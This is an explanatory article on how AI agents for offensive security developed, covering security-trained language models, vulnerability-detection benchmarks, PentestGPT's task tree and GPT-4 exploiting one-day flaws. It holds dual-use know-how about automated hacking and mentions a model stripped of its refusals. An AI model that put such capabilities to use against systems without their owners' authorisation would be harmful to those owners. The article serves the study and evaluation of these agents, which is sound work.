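# How AI agents for offensive security developed, from knowledge models to workflow agents to trained agents

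## The three stages and the terms needed to follow them

Offensive security is the practice of attacking computer systems to find weaknesses, usually so that the owners can fix them before criminals or hostile states exploit them. Since about 2023, researchers and companies have built AI agents that do parts of this work, and some that attempt all of it.

The usual lawful form of the work is the penetration test, in which an organisation authorises people to break into its own systems. The *penetration testing* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes assessors who work under specific constraints and mimic real attacks. They mostly look for combinations of flaws that give more access than a single flaw would. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre runs a scheme, described in *CHECK penetration testing*, for companies it trusts to test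 government departments and critical national infrastructure. Testers use "the same tools and techniques as an adversary might", so the owner's permission is the main difference between them and intruders.

A penetration test goes further than a vulnerability assessment. An assessment usually runs automatically and stops after identifying weaknesses, while a penetration tester explores the system, mostly by hand, and exploits a real weakness (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026, *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*). He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, divide a complete test into reconnaissance, scanning, exploitation, privilege escalation (gaining rights beyond those from the first break-in), lateral movement (going from one machine to another) and reporting. Each phase needs its own expertise, which makes testing expensive, and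 that expense is a large part of the case for automating it.

Security testers used automated tools long before language models, including scanners such as Nessus and exploit toolkits such as Metasploit, which follow signatures and scripts. According to *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agents in cybersecurity, these older systems run a fixed workflow until a person edits the rules, whereas an agent built on a language model adjusts its next action based on the result of the last one.

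### From a flaw to an exploit

In a program that opens image files, the parser is the part that reads a file's bytes and interprets them. Each file might begin with a number for the length of the data that follows, and the parser might copy that much data into a block of memory without checking that it fits. Ordinary files cause no trouble, but a malformed file with too large a number makes the parser write past the end of the block, which may crash the program.

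The missing check is the flaw, or vulnerability. The malformed file is a proof of concept (PoC), an input that shows the flaw is real. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites industry reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla that attribute more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities to errors of this kind, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not access. These errors are fairly easy for a machine to confirm. A sanitizer, which a developer builds into the program when compiling it, checks memory operations as the program runs. When it detects an error, it stops the program and reports the error's type and location.

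Finding the malformed file is the harder part. The standard automated method is fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, has found over 13,000 vulnerabilities since 2016, but the median flaw went undetected for 324 days. Human experts need around five hours to reproduce a publicly described flaw. *CyberGym* is a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) built from 1,507 past flaws, most of them found by OSS-Fuzz. An agent receives the code and a description of the flaw, and must write a proof of concept (PoC). The PoC counts only if it crashes the unrepaired version of the program but not the repaired one, which rules out crashes with other causes.

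A crash alone is only a nuisance. An exploit is an input or program that uses the flaw to gain something the attacker should not have, such as another user's files or the ability to run their own code. To turn the crashing image file into an exploit, an attacker has to use the stray overwrite to control what the program reads and writes, and then what it does. Modern systems make this harder, for instance by placing code and data at unpredictable addresses.

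*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents could turn a PoC into an exploit. It covered 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, in the JavaScript engine of Google's browser and in the Linux kernel. Each flaw came with a working PoC, and the agent's only task was to extend it into an exploit. In May 2026, with standard defences switched off and two hours per flaw, the strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded on 157 flaws and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. A high score for writing PoCs is therefore weak evidence of skill at exploitation, and it matters throughout this history which of the two a result measures.

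*ExploitGym* confirms success in the same way as a capture-the-flag exercise (CTF), a security puzzle that a player solves by obtaining a hidden string, the flag. The benchmark generates a fresh flag for each target and stores it where only code with stolen privileges can reach it. A second AI agent then reads the record of the attempt to check that the first one used the intended flaw and not some easier way in. CTFs suit automated testing well because comparing two strings needs no judgement, but they make the contestant look more capable than it is. He et al. point out that a CTF typically presents one target, identified in advance, with nobody defending it.

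Two more terms describe who knows about a flaw. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's makers when someone finds it, and NIST's *zero day attack* entry defines the attack as one that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability. A one-day, sometimes called an n-day, is a flaw that the makers have disclosed but not everyone has fixed. If the image program's makers publish a repaired version, anyone can compare the old code with the new, see the added check and infer what was missing, while users who have not updated remain exposed. An agent working on a one-day therefore has a strong hint about where to look, which an agent hunting zero-days lacks.

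### Models, training and agents

A language model is a neural network that produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the network's units affect one another. Training adjusts these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides training into two parts. In pre-training, developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months to give it a broad base of information. For a language model, this means learning to predict general text. Post-training covers all later changes to the weights.

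Supervised fine-tuning, one form of post-training, continues training on a chosen set of examples, which in security might be experts' accounts of how they solved particular CTFs. In reinforcement learning, another form, the model produces its own outputs and is rewarded for the desirable ones. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check instead of human opinion, and the program that does the checking is called the verifier.

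A model alone can only write text. An agent is a model that pursues a goal by acting. It acts through a scaffold (sometimes called a harness), the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of actions. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model reads that output before writing the next command. The full record of one attempt is called a trajectory.

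The effects of model and scaffold are hard to separate in practice because published scores nearly always measure the two together. A higher score may come from better weights or from a better scaffold around the same weights. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a paper on diagnosing the failures of security agents, reviews earlier systems and concludes that performance in offensive security depends on more than the underlying model.

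### The three-stage table

In February 2026 Zhuo, Ding, Guo and Meng published *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, a position paper that later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML. One of its tables sets out what they call a practical evolution path for offensive-security agents, given below in slightly plainer words.

| Stage | Capability | Development approach | Status, early 2026 |
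|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge models | Analysing security issues | Pre-training on material from the field | Mature and widely available |
| Workflow agents | Exploiting vulnerabilities in limited scenarios | Prompting, with outside software directing the steps | Finding non-critical vulnerabilities and solving CTFs |
| Trained agents | Discovering zero-days | Post-training in cybersecurity environments | Underexplored |

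A knowledge model is trained on a large body of security writing. It can explain a weakness, classify a report or comment on code, but a person has to act on the answer.

A workflow agent acts through tools such as network scanners and decompilers (which turn compiled programs back into something like source code). Security experts write the prompts and set the order of steps. According to the paper, this procedure makes the model behave like a human practitioner, but it also limits the agent. The paper criticizes fixed pipelines, brittle reasoning, and systems that do not improve with experience.

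A trained agent is a model whose weights have been changed by training on attempts at security tasks. Zhuo and his co-authors expected security agents to develop this way because software engineering agents already had. Programs that repair bugs began as fixed sequences in which a language model retrieved code, proposed a patch and ran the tests. Once researchers had environments that could automatically run and check the result, they began to train models on the repairs. Security has comparable environments, such as cyber ranges, which are isolated networks where people practise attack and defence. Zhuo and his co-authors still called this stage underexplored, partly because attack data is scarce.

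The rows differ in whether the skill comes mainly from text the model read, a procedure people wrote, or the model's own attempts. These sources overlap, since a trained agent has also read a great deal and still runs inside a scaffold. One rough way to place a system is to imagine removing the expert procedure and leaving only a command line. Performance should then drop sharply for a workflow agent and less for a trained agent.

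The table's development column is a better guide to an agent's stage than the capability column. By 2025 the agents in Wang, Shi and colleagues' experiments had found 34 zero-days in open-source projects, some by accident while trying to reproduce a different flaw. These agents were general models in scaffolds, and the experimenters had not post-trained them on security tasks, so by how they were built they are workflow agents. Yet the table lists discovering zero-days under trained agents. The two would be consistent if all 34 were non-critical, but then the criterion would be severity for workflow agents and novelty for trained agents. It seems better to classify a system by how its makers built it and treat what it can find as a separate question.

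### One parser, three stages

In the image parser example, a knowledge model given the source code of the function that copies the data may well detect that nothing compares the stated length with the size of the block. It can name the type of error, explain why it is dangerous and suggest the missing check. But it may be wrong, for example if another part of the program rejects oversized files before they reach this function. The model cannot test this because it cannot run anything, and its answer can look just as confident when it is wrong.

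A workflow agent can find out by running the program. Its scaffold supplies a copy of the program with a sanitizer built in, a way to search the code, and a written routine for locating the suspect function, constructing a test file, running the program on it, studying the report and revising the file. The first file fails because the program rejects it as damaged before the copying starts. The agent reads the error message, looks up what the format requires and tries again, until either the sanitizer reports an illegal write or the attempts run out. When the same agent is given a parser for audio files the next day, it starts without anything it learned from the first task. If it wastes its first attempts on damaged files again, a person can add a line to the routine or the scaffold can store a note, but neither changes the model's weights.

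To produce a trained agent, developers would collect many such parsers with known flaws and have the model attempt each one repeatedly. A verifier runs the program on every test file and scores the attempt, and training then makes the behaviour in the successful attempts more likely. If files that satisfy the format succeed more often, the model should learn to build them that way without being told to. Much of the appeal of training is that the model might also pick up habits that no expert would have thought to write down.

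However, the model learns whatever the verifier rewards. If the verifier checks for a sanitizer report, the model learns to write PoCs. Training for exploitation needs a check more like the protected flag in *ExploitGym*, but the model succeeds less often under that check and so has less to learn from.

### Other ways of dividing the history

At least three other papers divide the same period, or a neighbouring one, into phases. A July 2026 paper by He and colleagues identifies four phases across 81 papers. In their account, text-only systems (2023) advised a human operator who had to type every command. Single agents with tools (2023 to 2024) removed the operator but lost track of long engagements, as the accumulated record outgrew what the model could use. Teams of agents (2024 to 2025) divided that record among specialists. Agents trained with RLVR (2025 to 2026) depended less on human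 demonstrations but needed very many attempts.

The survey presents each change as the answer to a bottleneck left by the previous phase. This account is partly persuasive, but the labels are loose. The survey describes PentestGPT, an early assistant for penetration testers, as a text-only system in its prose but labels it "tool-augmented" in its list of papers. Only four general-purpose systems in that list are labelled "RLVR-trained" (trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), and one of them, Cipher, learned by supervised fine-tuning on 300 write-ups of solved exercises. The survey also identifies a shortage of training data as the bottleneck for teams of agents, which is odd because those systems mostly ran on general models with no security training. This makes sense only if the data are the demonstrations already present in the pre-training text.

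Happe and colleagues, also writing in July 2026, count three stages that differ from Zhuo's. The first covers experiments in 2023, when people mostly used chat models interactively. The second covers 2024 and 2025, when tool calling and then reasoning models (which work through intermediate steps before answering) made autonomous agents practical. The third, for 2026, consists of off-the-shelf general models, which arrived from about November 2025. The reported success rates of cochise, an existing penetration-testing prototype, were 16 to 25 times higher with these new models.

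Of the rival accounts, this one is the hardest to fit into the three-stage table. Happe and his co-authors describe Claude Mythos Preview as not specifically trained for cybersecurity. If so, its skill lies in its weights, as a trained agent's should, but did not come from attempting security tasks, and the table has no row for that combination. Outsiders can seldom check such a description. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes how little the public knows about how developers build most advanced models, and a general model's post-training could include unannounced security exercises.

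The remaining scheme, from Vinay's *The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity* (2025), covers defensive agents that help security staff investigate alerts, and expressly excludes automated attack. Its five generations are single models working on text, agents with tools, teams of agents, agents confined to standardised tool interfaces, and pipelines that run an investigation from start to finish. None is defined by how the model was trained. The scheme is useful mainly as a comparison, since it shows defensive systems moving from text to tools to teams in much the same order as offensive ones.

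The schemes agree that text-only models came first and agents with tools followed. The early models they describe differ somewhat, because Zhuo's knowledge models were trained on security text, while the early systems in He's and Happe's accounts were mostly general chat models operated by a person. Vinay and He treat teams of agents as a separate phase, whereas Zhuo's table includes them as a kind of workflow. The schemes also define the latest stage differently, by security training, by stronger general models or by autonomy.

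All four were made after the fact to sort systems that other people had built for their own purposes, so their dates overlap. Zhuo's table also looks ahead, and the same paper recommends moving from workflow agents to trained ones, so Zhuo had a reason to present trained agents as the next step. The stages are still useful for putting the record in order, but they are weak evidence that the field had to pass through them, or that one kind of agent stopped mattering when the next appeared.

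## 2021 to 2025, language models trained on security text

The earliest knowledge models were CyBERT (2021), SecureBERT (2022) and CTI-BERT (2023). They were encoders, networks that turn a passage into numbers representing each word in its context, and they could not answer questions. They follow the design of BERT, a general-purpose encoder that Google released in 2018. To train one, researchers collect security writing, hide some of the words and have the network guess them from the words on either side. Nobody needs to label the text because the hidden words are the correct answers. To guess well, the network has to learn what words such as "worm" and "payload" mean in security reports, where their meanings differ from those in ordinary English.

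An encoder needs a second round of training before it can do a specific task. To sort threat reports by type, for example, a team adds a small output layer and trains it on reports that people have already sorted. Each new task needs its own labelled examples. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo and his co-authors say that this task-by-task adaptation, along with closed datasets, limited how far the approach could scale. The encoders were also small. CodeBERT, a similar encoder for program code, has 125 million weights, while the models that replaced these encoders have about 8 billion.

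### Continued pre-training

General training gives a generative model such as Llama, Meta's freely downloadable series, some knowledge of security. Continued pre-training resumes next-word prediction on security text alone, but it is hard to find enough of that text. For *Primus*, Yu, Chiang and colleagues (2025) started with 191 million tokens (words or pieces of words) that their employer, the security company Trend Micro, had collected from reputable sources and its own threat experts. More than half were descriptions of individual vulnerabilities. They then trained a small encoder to recognise similar text and ran it over FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages. This produced 15.3 billion tokens, and removing duplicates left 2.57 billion.

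*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* describes Foundation-Sec-8B, which Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025) trained at Cisco on 5.1 billion tokens. They crawled the web themselves because the filters behind collections like FineWeb discard useful material. For example, a language filter may not recognise vulnerability descriptions as English because they are so full of code, abbreviations and sentence fragments. About 0.6% of the 4 tebibytes they downloaded remained as clean text.

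Both teams started from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, though Yu and colleagues used the variant Meta had tuned to follow instructions. Scores are percentages except in the last row.

| Test | Task | Primus, before and after | Foundation-Sec-8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root-cause mapping | Assign a published flaw to one of over 900 types of weakness | 59.1 → 67.8 | 63.0 → 72.0 |
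| Threat-intelligence quiz | Multiple choice | 64.2 → 66.8 | 62.3 → 66.2 |
| CyberMetric | Multiple choice | 85.6 → 86.6 | 84.8 → 84.8 |
| SecBench | Multiple choice | – | 73.5 → 72.3 |
| SecEval | Multiple choice | 49.7 → 50.1 | – |
| CISSP | Multiple choice, from a professional certificate | 70.7 → 72.3 | – |
| Technique extraction | List the attack techniques a report describes | 27.2 → 31.4 | – |
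| Severity prediction | Score a flaw from 0 to 10 | error 1.27 → 1.09 | – |

Both models gained about nine points on root-cause mapping and little or nothing on the broad quizzes. Some of the root-cause gain may come from recalling answers seen in training, since web pages about a published flaw often state its type next to the description.

Yu and colleagues report a 15.88% improvement, but this figure overstates the gain. It compares total scores before and after training (2.29 and 2.66), where each total is the sum of six scores minus the error in predicting severity. The error is measured in points on a ten-point scale, while the other scores are fractions of one, and the fall in the error accounts for about half of the gain. The other six scores rose by an average of three percentage points. The experiment is more informative about the effect of different training data. The curated text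 alone raised the total by 2%, while the much larger web collection alone raised it by 11.5%.

Retraining a language model on one subject can worsen its performance on others, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The effect was mild in Foundation-Sec-8B, which lost 2.4 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

### Instruction tuning

After continued pre-training, a model tends to continue a text instead of answering a question about it. Instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on pairs of requests and good answers, corrects this. For Primus, Yu and colleagues used 835 examples with answers written by GPT-4o. About 500 covered security work, such as explaining an alert, analysing a suspicious command or fixing a cloud configuration, and the rest were general conversation. The tuned model still scored lower than the original Llama for general helpfulness, 7.91 out of 10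 against 8.35. Blending its weights with Llama's in a three-to-one ratio raised the score to 8.29 and kept nearly all the security gains.

CyberPal extended instruction tuning by having security experts direct what the instructions covered. According to Zhuo et al., CyberPal 2.0 trained smaller specialised models on an enriched set of expert-curated examples.

Instruction tuning seems to change how a model answers more than what it knows. WhiteRabbitNeo, a version of Llama that its makers tuned for offensive work and stripped of refusals, scored within one point of plain Llama on every test that Kassianik and colleagues ran, in both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions. Refusals still matter in practice. Kassianik's team lists the restrictions on commercial models among the reasons security staff have been slow to adopt them, and a penetration tester might reasonably choose a model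 that answers over one that scores slightly higher.

The final step for Primus was to train on worked solutions from o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Yu and colleagues credit this with a 10% gain on the certificate questions, from 70.7% to 77.8%. However, the 70.7% is Llama's score when it had to answer immediately. It scored 72.9% when it could write out its reasoning first, and 75.8% after training on the same worked solutions without any security pre-training, so the security text itself accounts for about two points of the gain.

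### What knowledge tests leave out

These models do best at turning one kind of security text into another. Kassianik and colleagues describe pilots and deployments in which Foundation-Sec-8B summarises alerts, builds incident timelines, ranks vulnerabilities by likely impact and drafts penetration-test reports. After further tuning to identify attack techniques in threat reports, it beat a Llama model of similar size by more than 10% in Cisco's internal tests. A person can check each of these outputs before anyone acts on it.

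Kassianik's team ruled out tests with open answers because models that have had only pre-training do not follow instructions reliably. This is partly why most of the tests in the table are multiple choice. But multiple-choice questions are easier, because the model only has to pick the right answer from four options. Llama got 85% on CyberMetric before it had any extra security training.

Language models score lower on security questions that don't offer multiple-choice answers. Yu and colleagues collected worked solutions by asking o1-preview each question once or twice and keeping the correct answers. The model answered 806 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly and mapped 728 of 1,000 vulnerabilities to the right root cause. It rated severity correctly in 231 of 1,000 cases and identified the attack techniques in 2 of 60 reports.

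Even the open questions require only one answer from the model. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) observes that analysts rarely finish a task with a single answer, and instead form a hypothesis, run a tool, read the output and revise the plan. A knowledge model would very likely choose correctly if a quiz asked which type of weakness the image parser in the earlier example has. But no quiz question tests whether the model could recover, as the workflow agent had to, when the program rejected its first file. A high score therefore shows that a model knows the vocabulary an agent needs, but gives little evidence that it can test and revise a plan.

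### Finding flaws in code

Deciding whether code contains a flaw is the hardest analysis task researchers set these models, and for years the published scores were too high because of problems in the datasets. Large datasets such as BigVul start from commits (recorded changes to a program's code) that fixed a vulnerability, and label every function the commit touched as vulnerable. But programmers often tidy the surrounding code in the same commit. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 25% of the functions BigVul labels vulnerable really were, based on hand-checked samples. For the most accurate of the automatically labelled datasets, the figure was 60%. In one dataset, 18.9% of the vulnerable functions in the test portion were exact copies of functions in the training portion, so a model could classify those correctly from memory.

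Ding's team built a replacement, PrimeVul. It labels a function as vulnerable only if it was the only function the fix changed, or if the official description of the flaw identifies it. The team removed duplicates, trained models on older code and tested them on newer code. When labels were checked by hand, 86% were correct under the first rule and 92% under the second.

Scores were much lower on PrimeVul. StarCoder2, a code model with 7 billion weights, had an F1 score of 68.26% when trained and tested on BigVul. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of flaws caught.) The same trained model scored 3.09% when tested on PrimeVul. That comparison is a little unfair because the model was trained on BigVul's bad labels, but training on PrimeVul raised the score only to 18.05%.

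F1 scores are lower on PrimeVul partly because its labels are better and partly because under 3% of the functions in its test set are vulnerable. F1 falls when flaws are rarer, even if the detector stays the same. Suppose a detector catches 80% of flaws and wrongly flags 20% of sound functions. Its F1 is 80% when half the functions are flawed, but about 18% at PrimeVul's proportions, because false alarms far outnumber real finds.

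Ding and colleagues also ran a test that avoids this problem. They paired each vulnerable function with its repaired version, which often differs by a line or two, and counted a pair as correct only if the model judged both versions correctly. StarCoder2 got 35% of BigVul's pairs right but only 2.3% when trained and tested on PrimeVul, which confirmed the collapse in performance.

GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, got 12.94% of PrimeVul's pairs right, while random guessing got 22.70%. It did worse than chance mainly because it usually responded to what the two versions had in common and gave both the same verdict, calling both vulnerable in 54% of pairs and both safe in 24%. When it gave them different verdicts, it correctly identified the vulnerable version about three times in five.

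A single function may also contain too little information to show whether it is vulnerable, because a check that seems to be missing may be elsewhere in the program. Ding and colleagues conceded that even a human might be unable to tell from the function alone. They recommended giving models more context and teaching them to reason in steps.

### What VulnLLM-R changed

In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to write out how a program would behave before judging whether it was vulnerable. The training examples came from two larger open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Each model analysed every training sample eight times, and the researchers kept the shortest chain of reasoning that ended in the right answer. When every attempt failed, they wrote short guidance on that type of weakness and asked the models again, which yielded around 30% more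 usable examples. They removed the guidance before training, so the small model had to learn the analysis without it.

VulnLLM-R reached F1 scores of 0.723 for Python, 0.737 for C and 0.870 for Java. On the team's tests, it beat both of its teacher models and two much larger commercial models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Zhuo and his co-authors list 12.9% for PrimeVul and 77.8% for VulnLLM in a table of the best results on security benchmarks, but the two scores are not directly comparable. The first is GPT-4's 2024 score on pairs of vulnerable and patched functions. The second seems to be the average of VulnLLM-R's three F1 scores, which comes to 77.7%. Random guessing gets about a quarter of pairs right, while F1 has no fixed baseline. Half of the Python functions and more than half of the Java functions in VulnLLM-R's test are flawed, so false alarms lower F1 far less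 than they would on PrimeVul's full test set. Nie and colleagues used some PrimeVul functions but first discarded those with too little context to judge. Their test is stricter in one respect, because the model must also name the type of weakness.

The Java score, which raises the average, deserves particular caution. All the Java samples come from Juliet, a suite of artificial test programs, and Ding and colleagues warn that artificial examples miss much of the complexity of real flaws. VulnLLM-R had never trained on Java, but it had trained on Juliet's C and C++ programs, which are similar in style. Another comparison in the same paper gives 0.601 for C and C++ together, presumably on a different mix of samples.

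The best evidence that reasoning helps comes from a second version of the model, which Nie and colleagues trained to give verdicts without reasoning. This version beat the reasoning model on the full Python and C tests, scoring 0.797 and 0.784. On types of weakness absent from its training, it fell to 0.497 and 0.683, while the reasoning model scored 0.719 and 0.776. Reasoning seems to improve results on unfamiliar flaws and slightly worsen them on familiar ones. The Python test has only 142 functions, so the exact size of the difference there is uncertain.

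Models still struggled to account for context. In one case, VulnLLM-R flagged a function that checks whether a file exists and then opens it, because an attacker might swap the file between the two steps. That is a valid concern in general, but here the file was probably in a protected system directory, where ordinary users cannot swap it. Most evaluations would not have examined this reasoning. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection (2025)* criticises earlier studies for not checking the reasons models gave, which meant that a correct verdict reached for the wrong reason counted as fully correct.

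To give VulnLLM-R context, Nie and colleagues placed it in a scaffold that supplies the functions leading to the one it is examining and lets it look up others by name. They fine-tuned it on records of o3 doing the same job, then tested it on five real projects in which the organisers of a US government competition had planted flaws. Two commercial models in the same scaffold found somewhat more of the flaws but raised many more false alarms. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 1,834 of the 3,347 functions in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program with two flaws in scope. VulnLLM-R had the lowest false-alarm rate of the three and finished each project within an hour. It also found 15 zero-days in current versions of five popular projects.

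At that point VulnLLM-R is no longer just a knowledge model, because it uses a tool and has trained on records of tool use. But its only tool retrieves source code, so it cannot run a program to check its verdict. An attempt to improve it with reinforcement learning instead made it more likely to call code safe, probably because reporting a flaw risked a penalty for naming the wrong type.

### Whether the stage is mature

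Zhuo and his co-authors call knowledge models "mature and widely available". The models are widely available. Cisco released Foundation-Sec-8B publicly, and Yu and colleagues promised to release all their models and datasets under open licences, although Zhuo's paper describes the Primus data as unreleased. The models are mature at summarising and classifying reports, which companies already use them for, but not at detecting flaws in code, for which Zhuo's own table includes the 12.9% figure.

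It is also doubtful how much the specialised training adds, because general models were often ahead in 2025. In tests by Kassianik and colleagues, the 70-billion-weight Llama, which had no security training, beat Foundation-Sec-8B on three of the four security benchmarks, including by 11 points on SecBench. Foundation-Sec-8B led on root-cause mapping by 1.1 points, less than the variation between its own runs. Google's SecGemini had the strongest results in that comparison, scoring 86% on both threat-intelligence tests. It combines a large general reasoning model with live threat data, so it can look up much of what a smaller model would have to memorise.

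Cisco's follow-up adds instruction tuning. According to the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report (2025)*, two of its six security scores were higher than those of Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama, one of them by 24%, and the other four were 2 to 5% lower. An organisation may still prefer a small specialised model because it can run the model on its own machines, keep confidential code and alerts in-house, and pay less for each query.

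On performance, VulnLLM-R is the strongest case for specialisation, since it beat much larger general models at a difficult task. But those models dated from early 2025, before the ones that Happe and his co-authors credit with the jump in penetration-testing results from November of that year. VulnLLM-R also benefited from progress in general models. When Nie and colleagues applied the same recipe to Qwen3-8B, a newer general model of similar size, the Python score rose from 0.730 to 0.798 and the C and C++ score from 0.601 to 0.649, while the Java score fell by about one point.

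## 2023 to 2024, prompted agents with security tools

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, security staff began asking chat models what to try next while they worked. *PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured how far penetration testers could get by following such advice. The study used 13 practice machines from HackTheBox and VulnHub, two training platforms for penetration testers, and divided the work of breaking into the machines into 182 sub-tasks, such as scanning a network or cracking a password. Certified testers typed the commands proposed by one of three general models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Google's Bard, and reported the results back to it. They were told not to correct the model, even when they saw a clear error.

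GPT-4 did best, completing 95 sub-tasks and getting into five machines: four of the seven easy ones, one of the four medium ones and neither of the two hard ones. All three models could usually choose a suitable tool, read its output and suggest a next step. They were worse at keeping track of the whole test, and tended to pursue whatever had come up last. On one machine, getting in required noticing that a file-upload service and a website shared files. GPT-4 found the weakness in the upload service but never connected it to the website.

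### The task tree and the human typist

To fix this, Deng and colleagues built PentestGPT, which divides the work among three separate conversations with the same model. The main one maintains a task tree, an outline of the test with a status for each entry. Early on, the tree might record that a completed port scan found a file server and a website, and that two checks of the website remain. After each result, the model updates the tree, and a verification step checks that only the lowest-level entries have changed, which makes it harder for one mistake to corrupt the whole plan. The model then picks the most promising open task and passes it to the second conversation, which starts afresh and turns the task into exact commands. The third condenses long tool outputs and web pages before the main conversation reads them.

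A person still typed every command. PentestGPT therefore had a workflow agent's procedure without its ability to act.

PentestGPT running on GPT-4 completed 58.6% more sub-tasks than GPT-4 alone, and got into six of the seven easy machines and two of the medium ones. The paper also reports a 228.6% gain over GPT-3.5, and the two percentages fit totals of 138 sub-tasks for PentestGPT, 87 for GPT-4 and 42 for GPT-3.5. But the paper's table lists 95 for GPT-4, which would make the gain over GPT-4 about 45%.

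The improvement is large on either figure, and most of it seems to come from the tree. With only the main conversation removed, the system completed 53.6% as many sub-tasks as the full version, fewer than GPT-4 completed without a scaffold. Removing the part that condenses outputs made little difference. However, the tree could not make up for missing knowledge. On GPT-3.5, PentestGPT got into only two machines, both easy.

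Results also varied a lot between attempts. PentestGPT with GPT-4 tried ten newer HackTheBox machines five times each. It got into five of them at least once, but only 17 of the 50 attempts succeeded.

### The loop of a tool-using agent

By 2023, some researchers had already built systems that ran a model's commands without a person typing them in. The 2023 system hackingBuddyGPT is listed by He and colleagues as the first in which a language model with a live connection to a machine tried to gain extra privileges on it. But connecting models to tools was tedious, according to Happe and colleagues, until tool calling became available during 2024. With tool calling, the model writes its request in a fixed format that the scaffold can run directly, so developers don't have to write code to work out which part of an answer is the command.

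Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, write the resulting loop as three operations, repeated at each time step t:

1. Act: (rₜ, aₜ) = Act(mₜ). The model reads its memory m and writes a response r, which contains an action a, usually a single command.
2. Execute: (sₜ, oₜ) = Execute(sₜ₋₁, aₜ). The scaffold runs the command, which may change the state s of the target, and returns an observation o.
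3. Update: mₜ₊₁ = Update(mₜ, rₜ, oₜ). The scaffold adds the response and the observation to the memory for the next step.

The loop ends when the agent submits an answer or runs out of steps. A knowledge model performs only the first operation. In the image parser example, the program rejects a damaged test file in the second operation, and the agent learns of the rejection in the third.

Scaffolds of the period differed mainly in what the model had to write at each step and what it could remember. Zhang and colleagues' agent had to reflect on the last output, restate its plan, reason about the next move and keep a log before giving a command. When it wrote only the command, it did slightly worse with both models tested, solving one fewer of the 40 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two fewer with GPT-4o, counting the best of three attempts.

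### What interactive tools added

A basic agent loop runs a command, waits for it to finish and returns the output. This works for a network scanner, but some of the most useful security programs do not finish by themselves. A debugger pauses another program partway through, lets the user inspect its memory and waits for the next instruction. Many CTF servers also send a prompt and wait for a reply. An agent limited to commands that finish has to script the whole exchange before it sees any of the responses.

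EnIGMA (Abramovich and colleagues, 2024) gave the model interactive tools for debugging and for connecting to remote servers. These tools keep a session open between steps, so the agent can read each response before choosing its next input. EnIGMA also had a summariser to shorten long outputs. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, later replaced this summariser with a lighter one because the original used up too much of the context, which is the text the model can take in at once.

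It is unclear how much the interactive tools contributed. In tests published in 2026, EnIGMA outscored D-CIPHER, a later system of cooperating agents, with each of three newer models, but the two systems differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the tools. Zhang and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison by giving their own agent a terminal that keeps its state between commands. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate rose from 17.5% of tasks to 20%, while GPT-4o's fell from 17.5% to 10%. They suggest that the terminal gave the agent more options but also more ways to go wrong, so a model that used it less well could do worse than without it.

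### One-day flaws, with and without the description

CTFs and practice machines are artificial, so *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent on flaws in real software. The test used 15 flaws that could be reproduced in isolation. Fourteen came from the public CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) database, which lists each disclosed flaw with a number and a short description. The flaws were in websites, Python packages and software for running isolated containers. More than half had a severity rating of high or critical in the database, and 11 became public after GPT-4's training cutoff.

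The scaffold was only 91 lines of code. It gave the model a web browser, a terminal, web search, a file editor and a way to run code. A detailed prompt encouraged the model to be creative and try different approaches. The researchers have not published the prompt, at OpenAI's request. They judged success by hand.

With the CVE description, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) at least once in five attempts. On average, 40% of attempts succeeded. Of the two flaws it failed to exploit, one was in a website that the agent could not navigate, and the other had a detailed description in Chinese, which may have confused an agent prompted in English. GPT-3.5 and eight open models exploited none of the flaws with the same scaffold. Two standard scanners also found none, although they could not be run against several of the flaws because of their type.

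PentestGPT had shown that a better procedure could improve the same model's results. Fang's system used a very simple procedure that worked with GPT-4 but failed with nine other models, so most of the skill evidently came from GPT-4. "Workflow agent" is therefore a loose label for Fang's system, which contained little expert workflow.

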